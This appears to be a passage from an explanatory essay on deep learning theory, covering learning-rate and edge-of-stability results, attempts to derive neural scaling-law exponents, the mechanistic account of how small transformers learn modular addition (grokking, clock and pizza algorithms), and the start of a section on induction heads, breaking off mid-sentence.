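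Theory also links the learning rate to the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch. With this method, doubling both the learning rate and the batch size leaves the course of training nearly unchanged, provided the network sees the same total number of examples. For optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, which are common for language models, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large needs twice the learning rate.

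### Training at the edge of stability

For a simple bowl-shaped loss, ½λθ², each step of gradient descent multiplies the weight θ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature. If λ is above 2/η, this factor is below −1, and θ swings back and forth across zero, farther each time. With a learning rate of 0.02, the limit is 100. At a curvature of 90, the swings shrink by a fifth with every step, while at 110 they grow by a fifth and are about six times as large after ten steps.

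In a real network the curvature differs from one direction to another, and researchers call the largest value the sharpness. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues trained three types of network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, computing each step from the full training set. At each learning rate they tried, the sharpness rose to about 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value. The networks kept learning, although the bowl formula would predict divergence.

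Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 how training stabilises itself. The loss can be pictured as a valley, ½S(y)x², where x is the position across the valley, y is the position along it, and S(y) is the curvature. When x swings from side to side, the loss has a slope along the valley of ½S′(y)x², so gradient descent moves y towards places where the valley is less curved, and bigger swings move it faster. Once the curvature drops below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the swings die down and the curvature can rise again.

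A 2025 account by Cohen and colleagues goes further and predicts the path of the weights. They split training into rapid oscillations and a smooth average path. The average path follows gradient descent with infinitely small steps and an added penalty on curvature, whose form and strength are determined by the learning rate. Simon and colleagues report that the predicted paths closely match those of realistic networks for several optimisers. They conclude that theorists now understand the learning rate mathematically in this setting.

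In this setting, each step uses the full training set, and nobody trains a large language model that way. Extending the account fully to small random batches remains an open problem. Theorists also lack a quantitative explanation of why the sharpness of realistic networks rises in the first place.

It is also unclear how sharpness affects generalisation. Many researchers have thought that networks generalise better when they settle in flatter parts of the loss. The blog post *thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in this field, questions that idea and speculates that flatness merely accompanies some more fundamental property. So the best numerical theory of a training path predicts where the weights will go but does not explain why the resulting network is right about new data.

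### Regularities that different networks share

Papyan and colleagues found in 2020 that, at the end of training, a classifier's last hidden layer maps all images of a class to nearly the same point. The points for different classes are spread around their common centre, separated by equal angles that are as wide as possible. With ten classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/9. Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises the usual classification loss when training also includes a small penalty on large weights.

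Quite different networks can also learn nearly the same function. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and two such models with different architectures produce almost identical images from the same starting noise. Theorists have accurately predicted some of this behaviour by assuming, among other things, that the networks rely mostly on nearby pixels.

Claims that different networks form similar internal representations are less secure. Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that the representations in language models become more like those in vision models as the language models improve. Simon and colleagues find this convergence encouraging, because behaviour shared by many systems should have an explanation that ignores most of their details. But they also cite a 2026 finding that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. A theory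 can't predict a definite amount of convergence until researchers agree on a measure.

### Scaling laws predict the loss, but theory does not yet predict the scaling laws

For language models, the most useful quantitative predictions come from experiments. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the exponents they measured. The right-hand columns of the table follow from those exponents, assuming nothing else limits the model.

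| Quantity | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% | about 9,100 times |
| Training data | 0.095 | 6.4% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3.4% | about a million times |

The returns to scale are small, but the scaling laws hold over many orders of magnitude. Developers can therefore train small models and forecast the loss of a much larger one before paying to train it.

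Researchers have revised the measured scaling laws after reanalysing them. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from a family of models called Chinchilla that GPT-3 and other large models had been trained on too little data for their size. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov reproduced the conflict between this result and Kaplan's, and traced it to whether the parameter count includes the parameters that convert words into numbers.

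They also warn against leaving out the loss that even a perfect model would have, since text is never fully predictable. Suppose this minimum loss is 2, and ten times more data reduces the loss from 4 to 3. The loss above this minimum halves, which gives an exponent of 0.30. Leaving out the minimum gives an exponent of 0.12 from the same two measurements.

Simon and colleagues say that no framework can robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings. *thoughts on learning mechanics* explains why they would make a good test of a theory. The exact value of an exponent may not matter much in itself, but it depends on the data, the architecture and the training method, so a correct prediction would suggest that theorists understood all three.

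The most direct attempt of 2026 starts from statistics of the text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, consider how far back in a text a model can learn to look. The correlation between two tokens that are n positions apart falls roughly as n^(−β). In a training set of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about

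n* = P^(1/(2β))

The uncertainty about the next token also falls as the model uses more of the preceding text, with an excess above the floor of about n^(−γ). Substituting n* for n gives

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, the researchers measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 and predicted an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For Wikipedia articles, they predicted 0.141 ± 0.025. They then trained small transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text. The exponents of the resulting curves agreed with the predictions within the uncertainties, although on TinyStories this held only when they fitted no more than the first 10 of 12 data points.

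This result is impressive because the researchers didn't adjust the formula to fit the curves. But they didn't compute γ from the text alone, because counting all the possible long passages is impractical. They estimated it from the losses of trained models and checked that several architectures gave consistent values. The formula also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything within its reach, which they expect to be false for shallow networks. The models in their experiments could use only a few tens of preceding tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the formula holds for commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens and can take in passages of 100,000 tokens or more.

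Many theories, including this one, attribute scaling laws to power laws in the data. Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether such data are necessary. They built a random network of about 8,000 points, each linked to roughly 13 others, and generated sequences by following links at random. Neither the links nor the sequences contained any power laws. Small transformers learned to predict the next point, and their loss still followed power laws, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The best exponential curves fitted several times worse.

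The data still made a difference. When the researchers trained transformers on progressively simpler imitations of English, ending with text in which each token depends only on the one before, the exponent for model size shifted steadily, while the exponent for dataset size stayed near 0.5.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that the exponents for language models don't depend on the details of the text at all. In their account, the last step of the network, which turns scores into probabilities, makes the excess loss fall as the cube root of training time. Another part of the loss falls in proportion to width m, because the network has to fit many features into limited space, and a third in proportion to depth ℓ, because the layers average out one another's errors:

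L = c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time, adjusted for the learning rate, and L₀ is the loss floor. The number of parameters is proportional to m²ℓ. If width and depth grow in proportion, the parameter count grows as the cube of the width, so the excess loss is inversely proportional to the cube root of model size. If each step uses new text, training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, which gives data the same exponent of one-third. Compute is best used by increasing model size and data in equal proportion, so the exponent for compute is one-sixth. Halving the excess loss would then take 64 times as much compute.

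Published results from larger language models lend this some support. The Chinchilla researchers reported an exponent of 0.28 for data, and a later reanalysis found 0.37. Liu and Gore also fitted their formula to two other families of models, but for these fits they fixed the exponents in advance and excluded models with too little training. They acknowledge that their hypothesis needs more verification. Two months earlier, Simon and colleagues had written that the observed exponents do not appear to be simple fractions.

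If Liu and Gore are right, changing the text should alter the coefficients but not the exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula implies that the exponents should change too. Their two predicted values don't show which is right, because they differ by less than twice their combined uncertainty. Some of the gap between 0.14 or 0.185 and one-third may come from the fitting, since Cagnetta and colleagues rescale the loss without subtracting a floor. A better test would be to train the same architecture on very different texts and treat the floor in the same way.

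Other attempts are more mathematical and further from practice. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives exact laws for a toy model that predicts each token from the one before it and represents tokens by fixed random numbers. The predicted curves closely match experiments on real text, but the model doesn't learn its own representations. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) proves an upper bound in which the excess loss shrinks with an exponent of 1/2 in both model size and data, and describes this as consistent with Kaplan's results. But an excess that shrinks with an exponent of 0.28 or 0.37 would eventually exceed such a bound, so the models in question presumably don't meet all the theorem's conditions. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that rigorous theory has only very recently reached shallow networks that learn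 features, and lists deep architectures and tasks like language modelling among the open problems.

### How much this shows

Scaling laws and learning-rate transfer have been useful for large language models, and Simon and colleagues also list some newer optimisers that theory helped to inspire. Saxe's equation and the full-batch account of the learning rate don't apply directly to these models. The formulas for scaling exponents fall between these two groups, as they have been tested on small transformers and fitted to published results.

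Simon and colleagues respond to several objections, including that competent people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without finding one. They answer that deep learning became successful only recently, that some phenomena worth explaining appeared only with the large models of the last few years, and that the field now attracts physicists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. Major sciences have also usually taken decades to develop.

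In reply to the objection that they study objects far more primitive than a language model, theorists agree that a full account will take a long time, but argue that theories of individual parts can be useful before then. The learning-rate results support this argument, since engineers can apply them without any theory of what the model has learned. Theorists also expect basic concepts to help people ask better practical questions, as the discovery of atoms did in other sciences.

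Some sceptics think the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of learning. Simon and colleagues say it needs both. The 2026 work on scaling laws by Cagnetta and colleagues suggests why, because it required statistics of the text as well as an assumption about how quickly deep networks learn. But a general theory of data is a long way off, and *thoughts on learning mechanics*, which is sympathetic to the programme, says its author has not yet come across a satisfying one.

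*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response on a discussion forum, finds the paper more convincing when it argues that there will be some theory than when it argues that the theory will be broad or useful. The reviewer argues that learning mechanics has mostly explained results researchers already knew, with μP as the notable exception. The reviewer thinks engineers could have found even μP's rules by experiment or with toy models, and reports hearing from engineers that academic theories of this sort haven't helped with language models in practice.

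The complaint that theory explains already known results is fair for the sharpness limit, which experiments revealed before theorists explained it. It is less fair to Cagnetta and colleagues, who obtained their exponents from separate measurements. A rule that engineers could have found by trial and error still counts as a successful prediction, but it weakens the case that engineers need the theory.

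One reader suggests in the comments that the failure of sophisticated theory to explain leading language models is evidence that the important complexity lies in the data. The reviewer replies that the random-label experiment of 2016 had already shown that a theory must refer to the structure of the task. The learner matters too, since some systems can't generalise from any amount of data.

The reviewer's objection that matters most for alignment is that learning mechanics does not try to discover the algorithm in any particular network, so it can't be used to audit one rigorously. Simon and colleagues list foundations for AI safety among their goals, but they intend to provide these partly by supporting interpretability.

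A theory of training could help interpretability in two ways. It could establish when the field's common assumptions hold: that features correspond to directions in a network's activations, that a mechanism occupies a limited set of components, that only a few features matter for any one input, and that complex computations consist of simpler parts. It could also explain why a mechanism forms at all. So far this is mostly a hope. A commenter on *the paper that killed deep learning theory* thinks physics before the Second World War had explained far more about the sun than learning mechanics has explained about the mechanisms inside networks.

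Interpretability has arguably given theory more than it has received. Theorists have often worked with artificial data with little structure, such as random numbers, whereas interpretability researchers find mechanisms that clearly reflect the structure of a task. Simon and colleagues cite several of these mechanisms that theorists have since tried to derive from the training process, including the waves of different frequencies that networks use to do modular arithmetic.

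## Modular addition, a network understood almost completely

Modular addition works like a clock face, where a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. The answer to adding a and b is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p, called the modulus. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tasks like this. The networks soon got every training example right but did badly on the others. Much later, with no change to the training, their accuracy on the unseen examples rose sharply. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

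In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network adds two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. It converts each symbol into a list of 128 learned numbers, called an embedding. An attention layer then mixes the two embeddings, in proportions that depend on the numbers being added, and passes the result to a layer of 512 neurons. The output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

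Each training step used all the training pairs and strong weight decay. The network had memorised the pairs by about step 1,400 but generalised only after around 10,000 steps.

### Adding by rotation

The trained network places the numbers on circles. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding contains the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the attention and neuron layers do with school trigonometry:

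cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

The last weights in the network compare the result with every possible answer c:

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc

For each of several frequencies, the network gives every possible answer c a score that is largest when c equals a + b, up to a multiple of 113. It then adds up the scores for each c.

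Adding 3 and 5 modulo 7 is simple enough to work by hand. At frequency 1, the number 3 is at 154.3° and the number 5 is at 257.1°. Their cosines are −0.901 and −0.223, and their sines are 0.434 and −0.975. The formulas give a cosine of 0.62 and a sine of 0.78 for the sum, which puts it at 51.4°, a seventh of a turn. This is the position of 1, the correct answer, since 8 is 1 more than 7. The table shows the scores, cos(2πk(8 − c)/7), for the three distinct frequencies.

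| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| k = 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Each frequency alone gives some wrong answers a fairly high score, but the waves agree only at the right answer and cancel everywhere else.

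With a modulus of 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues' network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's 1, because 14 × 8 = 112 and a full turn is 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the wrong answer would total about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

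The attention layer does the multiplication that the formulas require, which a layer that only adds up weighted inputs can't do. In two of its four parts, called heads, the mixing proportions are waves in a and b, and the layer multiplies them by embeddings that contain waves of the same frequency. The other two heads mainly amplify the embeddings.

### Testing the explanation

The researchers might have read an explanation this neat into the network. To test its faithfulness, or how closely it matches the network's computation, they replaced or deleted parts of the network and measured the loss. Random guessing would give a loss of 4.73.

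| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions of neuron activity that carry the five frequencies | 0.00000012 |
| Delete everything in the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Delete those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

Deleting everything the explanation leaves out made the network perform better. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because if it had missed something important, the deletion should have reduced accuracy. Deleting the parts it includes made the network perform worse than guessing. The fit isn't perfect. Sums of the predicted waves account for 95% of the variation in the scores, and 79 neurons don't closely follow a formula with a single frequency.

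Four more networks, trained from different random weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks. Nanda and colleagues also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of pairs used for training. They concluded that every network that generalised with weight decay used some version of the algorithm, although the waves sometimes fit the scores much less closely. In a network trained on 80% of the pairs, the waves accounted for only 64% of the variation in the scores.

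### What happens before the jump

Once the researchers knew the final mechanism, they could look for it in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change gradually while a mechanism forms, before the network's behaviour changes. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the scores. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with only those frequencies removed. The researchers used the two measures to divide training into three phases.

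1. Memorisation, up to step 1,400. Excluded loss falls along with the training loss, so the network fits the training pairs without the five frequencies.
2. Circuit formation, from step 1,400 to 9,400. Training and test loss barely change, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall. The network is coming to depend on the five frequencies for answers it had already memorised.
3. Cleanup, from step 9,400 to 14,000. Weight decay removes what is left of the memorised solution, and the test loss suddenly drops.

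Accuracy on unseen pairs therefore jumps after the network has built the mechanism. Until cleanup removes it, the leftover memorisation outweighs the mechanism's correct answers on those pairs.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) gives more direct evidence for this. Its networks have no attention layer, and their weights resemble square waves instead of smooth ones. The researchers trained some of them with so many wrong labels that they never generalised, scoring 0.40%. They then built idealised networks using the point where each neuron's wave started, and these scored 95.8%. The researchers conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. That seems partly right, but they supplied the rest of the idealised design themselves, already knowing what a finished network looks like.

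Progress measures have the same limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to this task and can't predict when a jump will happen.

Whether the networks grokked depended on regularisation and on the share of pairs used for training. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks never generalised. Networks trained on 30% to 50% of the pairs grokked, and those trained on 60% or more generalised at once. Those trained on 10% or 20% hadn't generalised after 40,000 steps.

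Nanda and colleagues suggest an explanation that resembles the argument about compression. A memorised solution has to grow with the training set, while the Fourier algorithm stays the same size. With enough data, the Fourier algorithm becomes the smaller solution, so weight decay favours it. The network still memorises first because that solution is easier to reach.

Varma and colleagues developed a similar idea into a theory in 2023, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one, and weight decay favours whichever needs smaller weights to produce equally strong scores. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the theory predicted two new effects that experiments then confirmed. One is ungrokking, in which a network that has generalised stops generalising when training continues on too few examples. The other is semi-grokking, in which the delayed improvement stops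 partway.

### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks solve the same task differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the algorithm described above, which they call the clock. They fixed the attention proportions in another network, which removed the easy way to multiply. That network still arranged the numbers in circles and got every answer right.

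This network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 10 and 6 lies towards 8, directly opposite 2. Both pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the line from 2 to 8. Every possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions nearest to each line look like slices of pizza, which gives the algorithm its name. The algorithm needs absolute values to treat opposite points alike, but it doesn't need multiplication.

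The pizza method has a weakness. The numbers 11 and 5 are opposite each other, and so are 12 and 6. Both midpoints fall at the centre, but the sums are 4 and 6. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. The scores for one circle reflect this:

clock: cos w(a+b−c)

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a+b−c)

The pizza algorithm's extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the score for the right answer depended on a − b. It did in the network with fixed attention. When they reduced that network's embeddings to one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%, with failures at particular values of a − b. Three circles together gave 91.4% accuracy, since each works poorly at different values of a − b.

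For each isolated circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores and the clock formula for about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, a fit of 75% might have looked like decent support for the clock. Some of the looser fits in the earlier study were in this range, so they are weak evidence about which algorithm those networks used.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the attention mechanism each network kept, from none to all. As the amount of attention increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks seemed to combine the two, using the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

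Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers met Zhong and colleagues' criterion for circular embeddings. Other networks, including some with perfect accuracy, arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves. The researchers left the algorithms of these networks for future study. The criterion was strict, so some of the excluded networks may have used a messier version of a known method, but it is clearly too general to say that networks add by rotation.

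Whether clocks and pizzas count as different also depends on the level of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about identifying a number from its remainders after several divisions. In one of the pizza networks, for example, a group of neurons with frequency 15 responds most strongly to numbers spaced about 4 (59/15) apart. This narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates. Groups with other frequencies narrow it to other sets, and only the right answer is in all of them. On this view, the clock and the pizza are two ways to carry out one step of a shared method. That description covers more networks, but it doesn't predict that a pizza network with a single circle will fail on numbers nearly opposite each other on that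 circle.

Researchers have also revised their accounts of networks trained on other operations. Modular addition is a group, a set of actions that can be done one after another and undone. Another group is the set of ways to shuffle five cards, where the order of two shuffles matters. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues reported that networks combine shuffles by a generalisation of the Fourier algorithm that uses matrices in place of angles. Later that year Stander and colleagues found a different method in similar networks, based on smaller groups contained within the larger one. Wu and colleagues then argued that both descriptions were incomplete and proposed one that unified them. All three teams could see every weight and test every input, so complete access doesn't guarantee that the first plausible account is right.

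### Why training produces waves

Other algorithms also fit the data, and *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) examined why training favours the Fourier algorithm. It studied a simpler network with one hidden layer, whose neurons square their input. Given the numbers a and b, a neuron computes (uₐ + v_b)². Expanding the square gives the term 2uₐv_b, so a single neuron can multiply uₐ by v_b.

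Their answer uses the margin, which is the gap between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one, on the input where this gap is smallest. Making all the weights larger can widen the margin, so it should be compared between networks with the same total weight size. An earlier theorem showed that, as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the best solutions have the largest possible margin. Morwani and colleagues proved that in any solution to modular addition with the largest possible margin, every neuron uses a single frequency. Other solutions without this structure also give the right answer for every pair, but their margins are smaller.

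The proof depends on the symmetry of the task. Because no pair of numbers is harder than another, the researchers can replace the worst-case margin with an average and then look for the best individual neurons. The proof also requires that the training set contain every possible pair, that the network have at least 4(p − 1) neurons (448 for a modulus of 113), and that weight size be measured in a particular way. It describes the best possible solution but does not prove that gradient descent finds it, although networks trained in the researchers' experiments came close.

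The theorem can't explain grokking, because it assumes that the training set contains every pair, which leaves none to generalise to. It also implies that all 56 frequencies appear, whereas the transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five. The two results are compatible, because the transformer had a different architecture and less training data. But although the theorem explains why waves are a good solution, it doesn't explain why that transformer used so few frequencies.

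### Why generalisation can come late

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay without referring to circuits. Training starts out lazy, and if the tangent kernel suits the task badly, the network fits the training data but gets new data wrong. Later it enters the rich regime, learns better features and generalises. They argue that grokking needs a kernel poorly matched to the task, a lazy start, and an intermediate amount of data, enough for the network to generalise eventually but not so much that test performance keeps pace with training performance from the beginning.

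The theory implies that a network that starts in the rich regime shouldn't grok. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) reports that Kumar and colleagues removed the delay in several settings by making training less lazy. It lists ways to do this, such as starting with smaller weights or scaling down the network's output, and attributes grokking to a poor starting point. Kumar and colleagues also found evidence for their account outside arithmetic, in networks trained on MNIST digits.

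The role of weight decay is less settled. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) gives a formal analysis in which the network quickly reaches the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards a rich one through weights that all fit the training data. In this analysis, weight decay triggers or speeds up the transition. The paper also cites earlier work in which the transition came later and less sharply without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw no generalisation without regularisation, but they may not have trained the network for long enough. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) concludes that the causal relationship between weight size and delayed generalisation is still unclear.

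None of this predicts that the features will be waves. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) tries to derive both the delay and the features from the equations of gradient descent for a two-layer network with a squared-error loss.

At first only the output layer learns, fitting the training pairs by combining the hidden neurons' random responses. A perfect fit would leave no error to drive changes in the hidden neurons, but weight decay prevents one by keeping the output weights slightly too small. The small remaining error is roughly proportional to the weight decay and contains information about the right answers. In an experiment with modulus 71, Tian's network, trained on 40% of the pairs, grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero.

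The remaining error then drives each hidden neuron separately, and the neuron's weights w climb the function

E(w) = ½ ‖Ỹᵀ σ(Xw)‖²

Here X contains the training inputs, σ(Xw) is the neuron's response to each input, and Ỹ records the right answers, adjusted to have an average of zero. If the neuron's responses are added up separately for each right answer, E measures how much these totals differ. A neuron that responds strongly to pairs adding up to 20 and weakly to pairs adding up to 50 therefore has a high E. Tian proves that, for neurons that square their input and an odd modulus, every peak of E is a wave of a single frequency.

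That result applies to the full table of pairs. Tian also proves that the peaks remain when the network trains on a large enough sample of the pairs, but that too small a sample produces peaks that don't generalise. Once some neurons have learned their features, the error changes in a way that pushes other neurons towards the features not yet learned.

This is the most complete of these accounts, because it connects weight decay, the delay, the amount of data and the waves. But the network it analyzes has no attention layer, and the derivation assumes that neurons don't influence one another at first. The derivation also requires the network to be wide but not too wide, because the signal to the hidden neurons vanishes at infinite width.

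### One frequency at a time

In a related theory from 2025, Kunin and colleagues described training that starts from very small weights as alternating between two processes. Most neurons are dormant, with weights near zero, and slowly turn towards whatever would best reduce the remaining error. When a neuron is well enough aligned, it grows quickly, and the loss drops. The other dormant neurons then turn towards the error that remains. Deep linear networks learn their modes in a similar sequence.

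In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to any finite group and to sequences of any length. They proved that, for modular addition, aligning with a single frequency is optimal for each dormant neuron. The network then learns the frequencies one after another, starting with those that are strongest in the input encoding of the numbers.

This prediction applies only when the frequencies differ in strength. If each number enters as an arbitrary symbol, as in the network of Nanda and colleagues, the frequencies are all equally strong and the theory doesn't predict an order. That would fit the finding that different random starts led to different frequencies, since nothing in the data favours one over another.

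Marchetti and colleagues also assume squared error, vanishingly small initial weights, neurons that apply a polynomial to their input, and training on every possible sequence. Experiments support their further assumption that neurons stay aligned with their frequency while they grow. Because the training set is complete, this theory doesn't address grokking either.

Theory predicts how large a network must be. For a modulus of 113, a two-layer network that adds k numbers needs about (k+1) · 2^(k−1) · 56 neurons, which is 336 for two numbers and more than 300,000 for ten. A deeper network can avoid this growth by adding the numbers in stages. Marchetti and colleagues constructed such networks by hand, but they haven't proved that gradient descent finds them.

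*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) claims an end-to-end account of how two-layer networks learn the task. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that such theories can start by rewriting the weights as a sum of waves, which assumes that waves are the right description. It also says that why training produces waves from the data is not fully explained. The objection is weaker against Tian's theory, whose function E is defined using only the data and the neuron's response. The waves appear as the peaks of E, although the proof uses waves as a tool.

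### Grokking without a neural network

In 2025 Mallinar and colleagues reported grokking in a method that uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent. They started with a kernel method, which predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. In each round they fitted it to the training data, measured which combinations of inputs its predictions were most sensitive to, and used the result to redefine similarity for the next round. The training error was zero in every round, but the test accuracy stayed near zero for a while and then rose quickly to 100%. The method had gradually learned features with a repeating structure, and the researchers gave theoretical evidence that it uses them to carry out the Fourier algorithm.

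Simpler methods can show the delay too. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites a proof of grokking in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights.

Since such different learners arrive at the same waves, the symmetry of modular addition probably matters more than the details of any one training method. A theory that relies on weight decay or small initial weights may correctly describe how a network learns the waves, but it can't fully explain why they appear.

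### How much of the puzzle this solves

Researchers can explain what this network computes better than they can for almost any other trained network. In the networks they took apart, they know the algorithm and roughly which parts carry out each step, and they have tested this account by deleting everything else. They would have to check a newly trained network separately, and a good fit to the clock formula wouldn't be enough.

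The algorithm also explains why the network generalises, in a way that the compression bound doesn't. The trigonometric identities hold for every pair of numbers, so a network that has placed all the numbers correctly on its circles will give the right answer even for pairs that weren't in its training data. The individual numbers do have to appear in training. In the main experiment, each number appeared in about 68 training pairs, so the test pairs were new combinations of numbers already used in training.

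Theory only partly explains why training finds this solution. The theories agree that each neuron learns a single frequency, but they prove this only for two-layer networks without attention, whose neurons square their input or apply another polynomial to it. Nobody has derived the five frequencies of the original transformer or the step at which it would generalise.

A guarantee is easy to get but has little to do with the explanation. A computer can run all 12,769 pairs and check the answers, and the result would be just as certain if nobody had ever heard of the Fourier algorithm. (Researchers have since used explanations of small models to prove things about them with less computation.)

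Several features of the network and the task made this possible. The network was small enough to examine by hand, though that still took a lot of work. The task was algebraic, so the waves belonged to an already well-developed branch of mathematics, and the task's symmetry made the theorems provable. Since the researchers could list every input, they could measure the effect of each deletion exactly and didn't have to worry about distribution shift.

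Language modeling has none of these advantages. Researchers have found Fourier features in large language models doing arithmetic, but addition is only one of these models' many abilities, and most of the others have no known formula to look for.

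## Induction heads and the study of how mechanisms form

Induction heads are among the few mechanisms in language models that are nearly as easy to describe as the Fourier algorithm. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found that some of these heads, called induction heads, complete repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, these heads make the model more likely to output B.

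Suppose a model is given the seven tokens in the top row below, with the name Dursley split into three tokens, and has to predict the eighth.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mr | D | urs | ley | met | Mrs | D |
| Token before it | – | Mr | D | urs | ley | met | Mrs |

At every position, a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and copies information about it into the current position. Position 3 then holds "urs" along with the information that "D" came just before it. The induction head, in a later layer, compares the current token, "D", with the previous-token information at each earlier position. It finds a match at position 3 and raises the probability of the token there, "urs". A standard transformer with one attention layer can't do this, because nothing at position 3 connects it to "D" until the first head has acted.

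The rule works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore tested for induction heads by showing a model the same sequence of random tokens twice. They checked whether, on the second pass, a head attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and raised its predicted probability. A head can also pass this test through a different mechanism. In GPT-2, they saw signs that the earlier head copies the position of the previous "D", and the later head attends to the position right after it.

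### The evidence of 2022

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without changing its weights. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the loss on the 500th.

In models with more than one layer, the difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed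 "Mrs" both times before.

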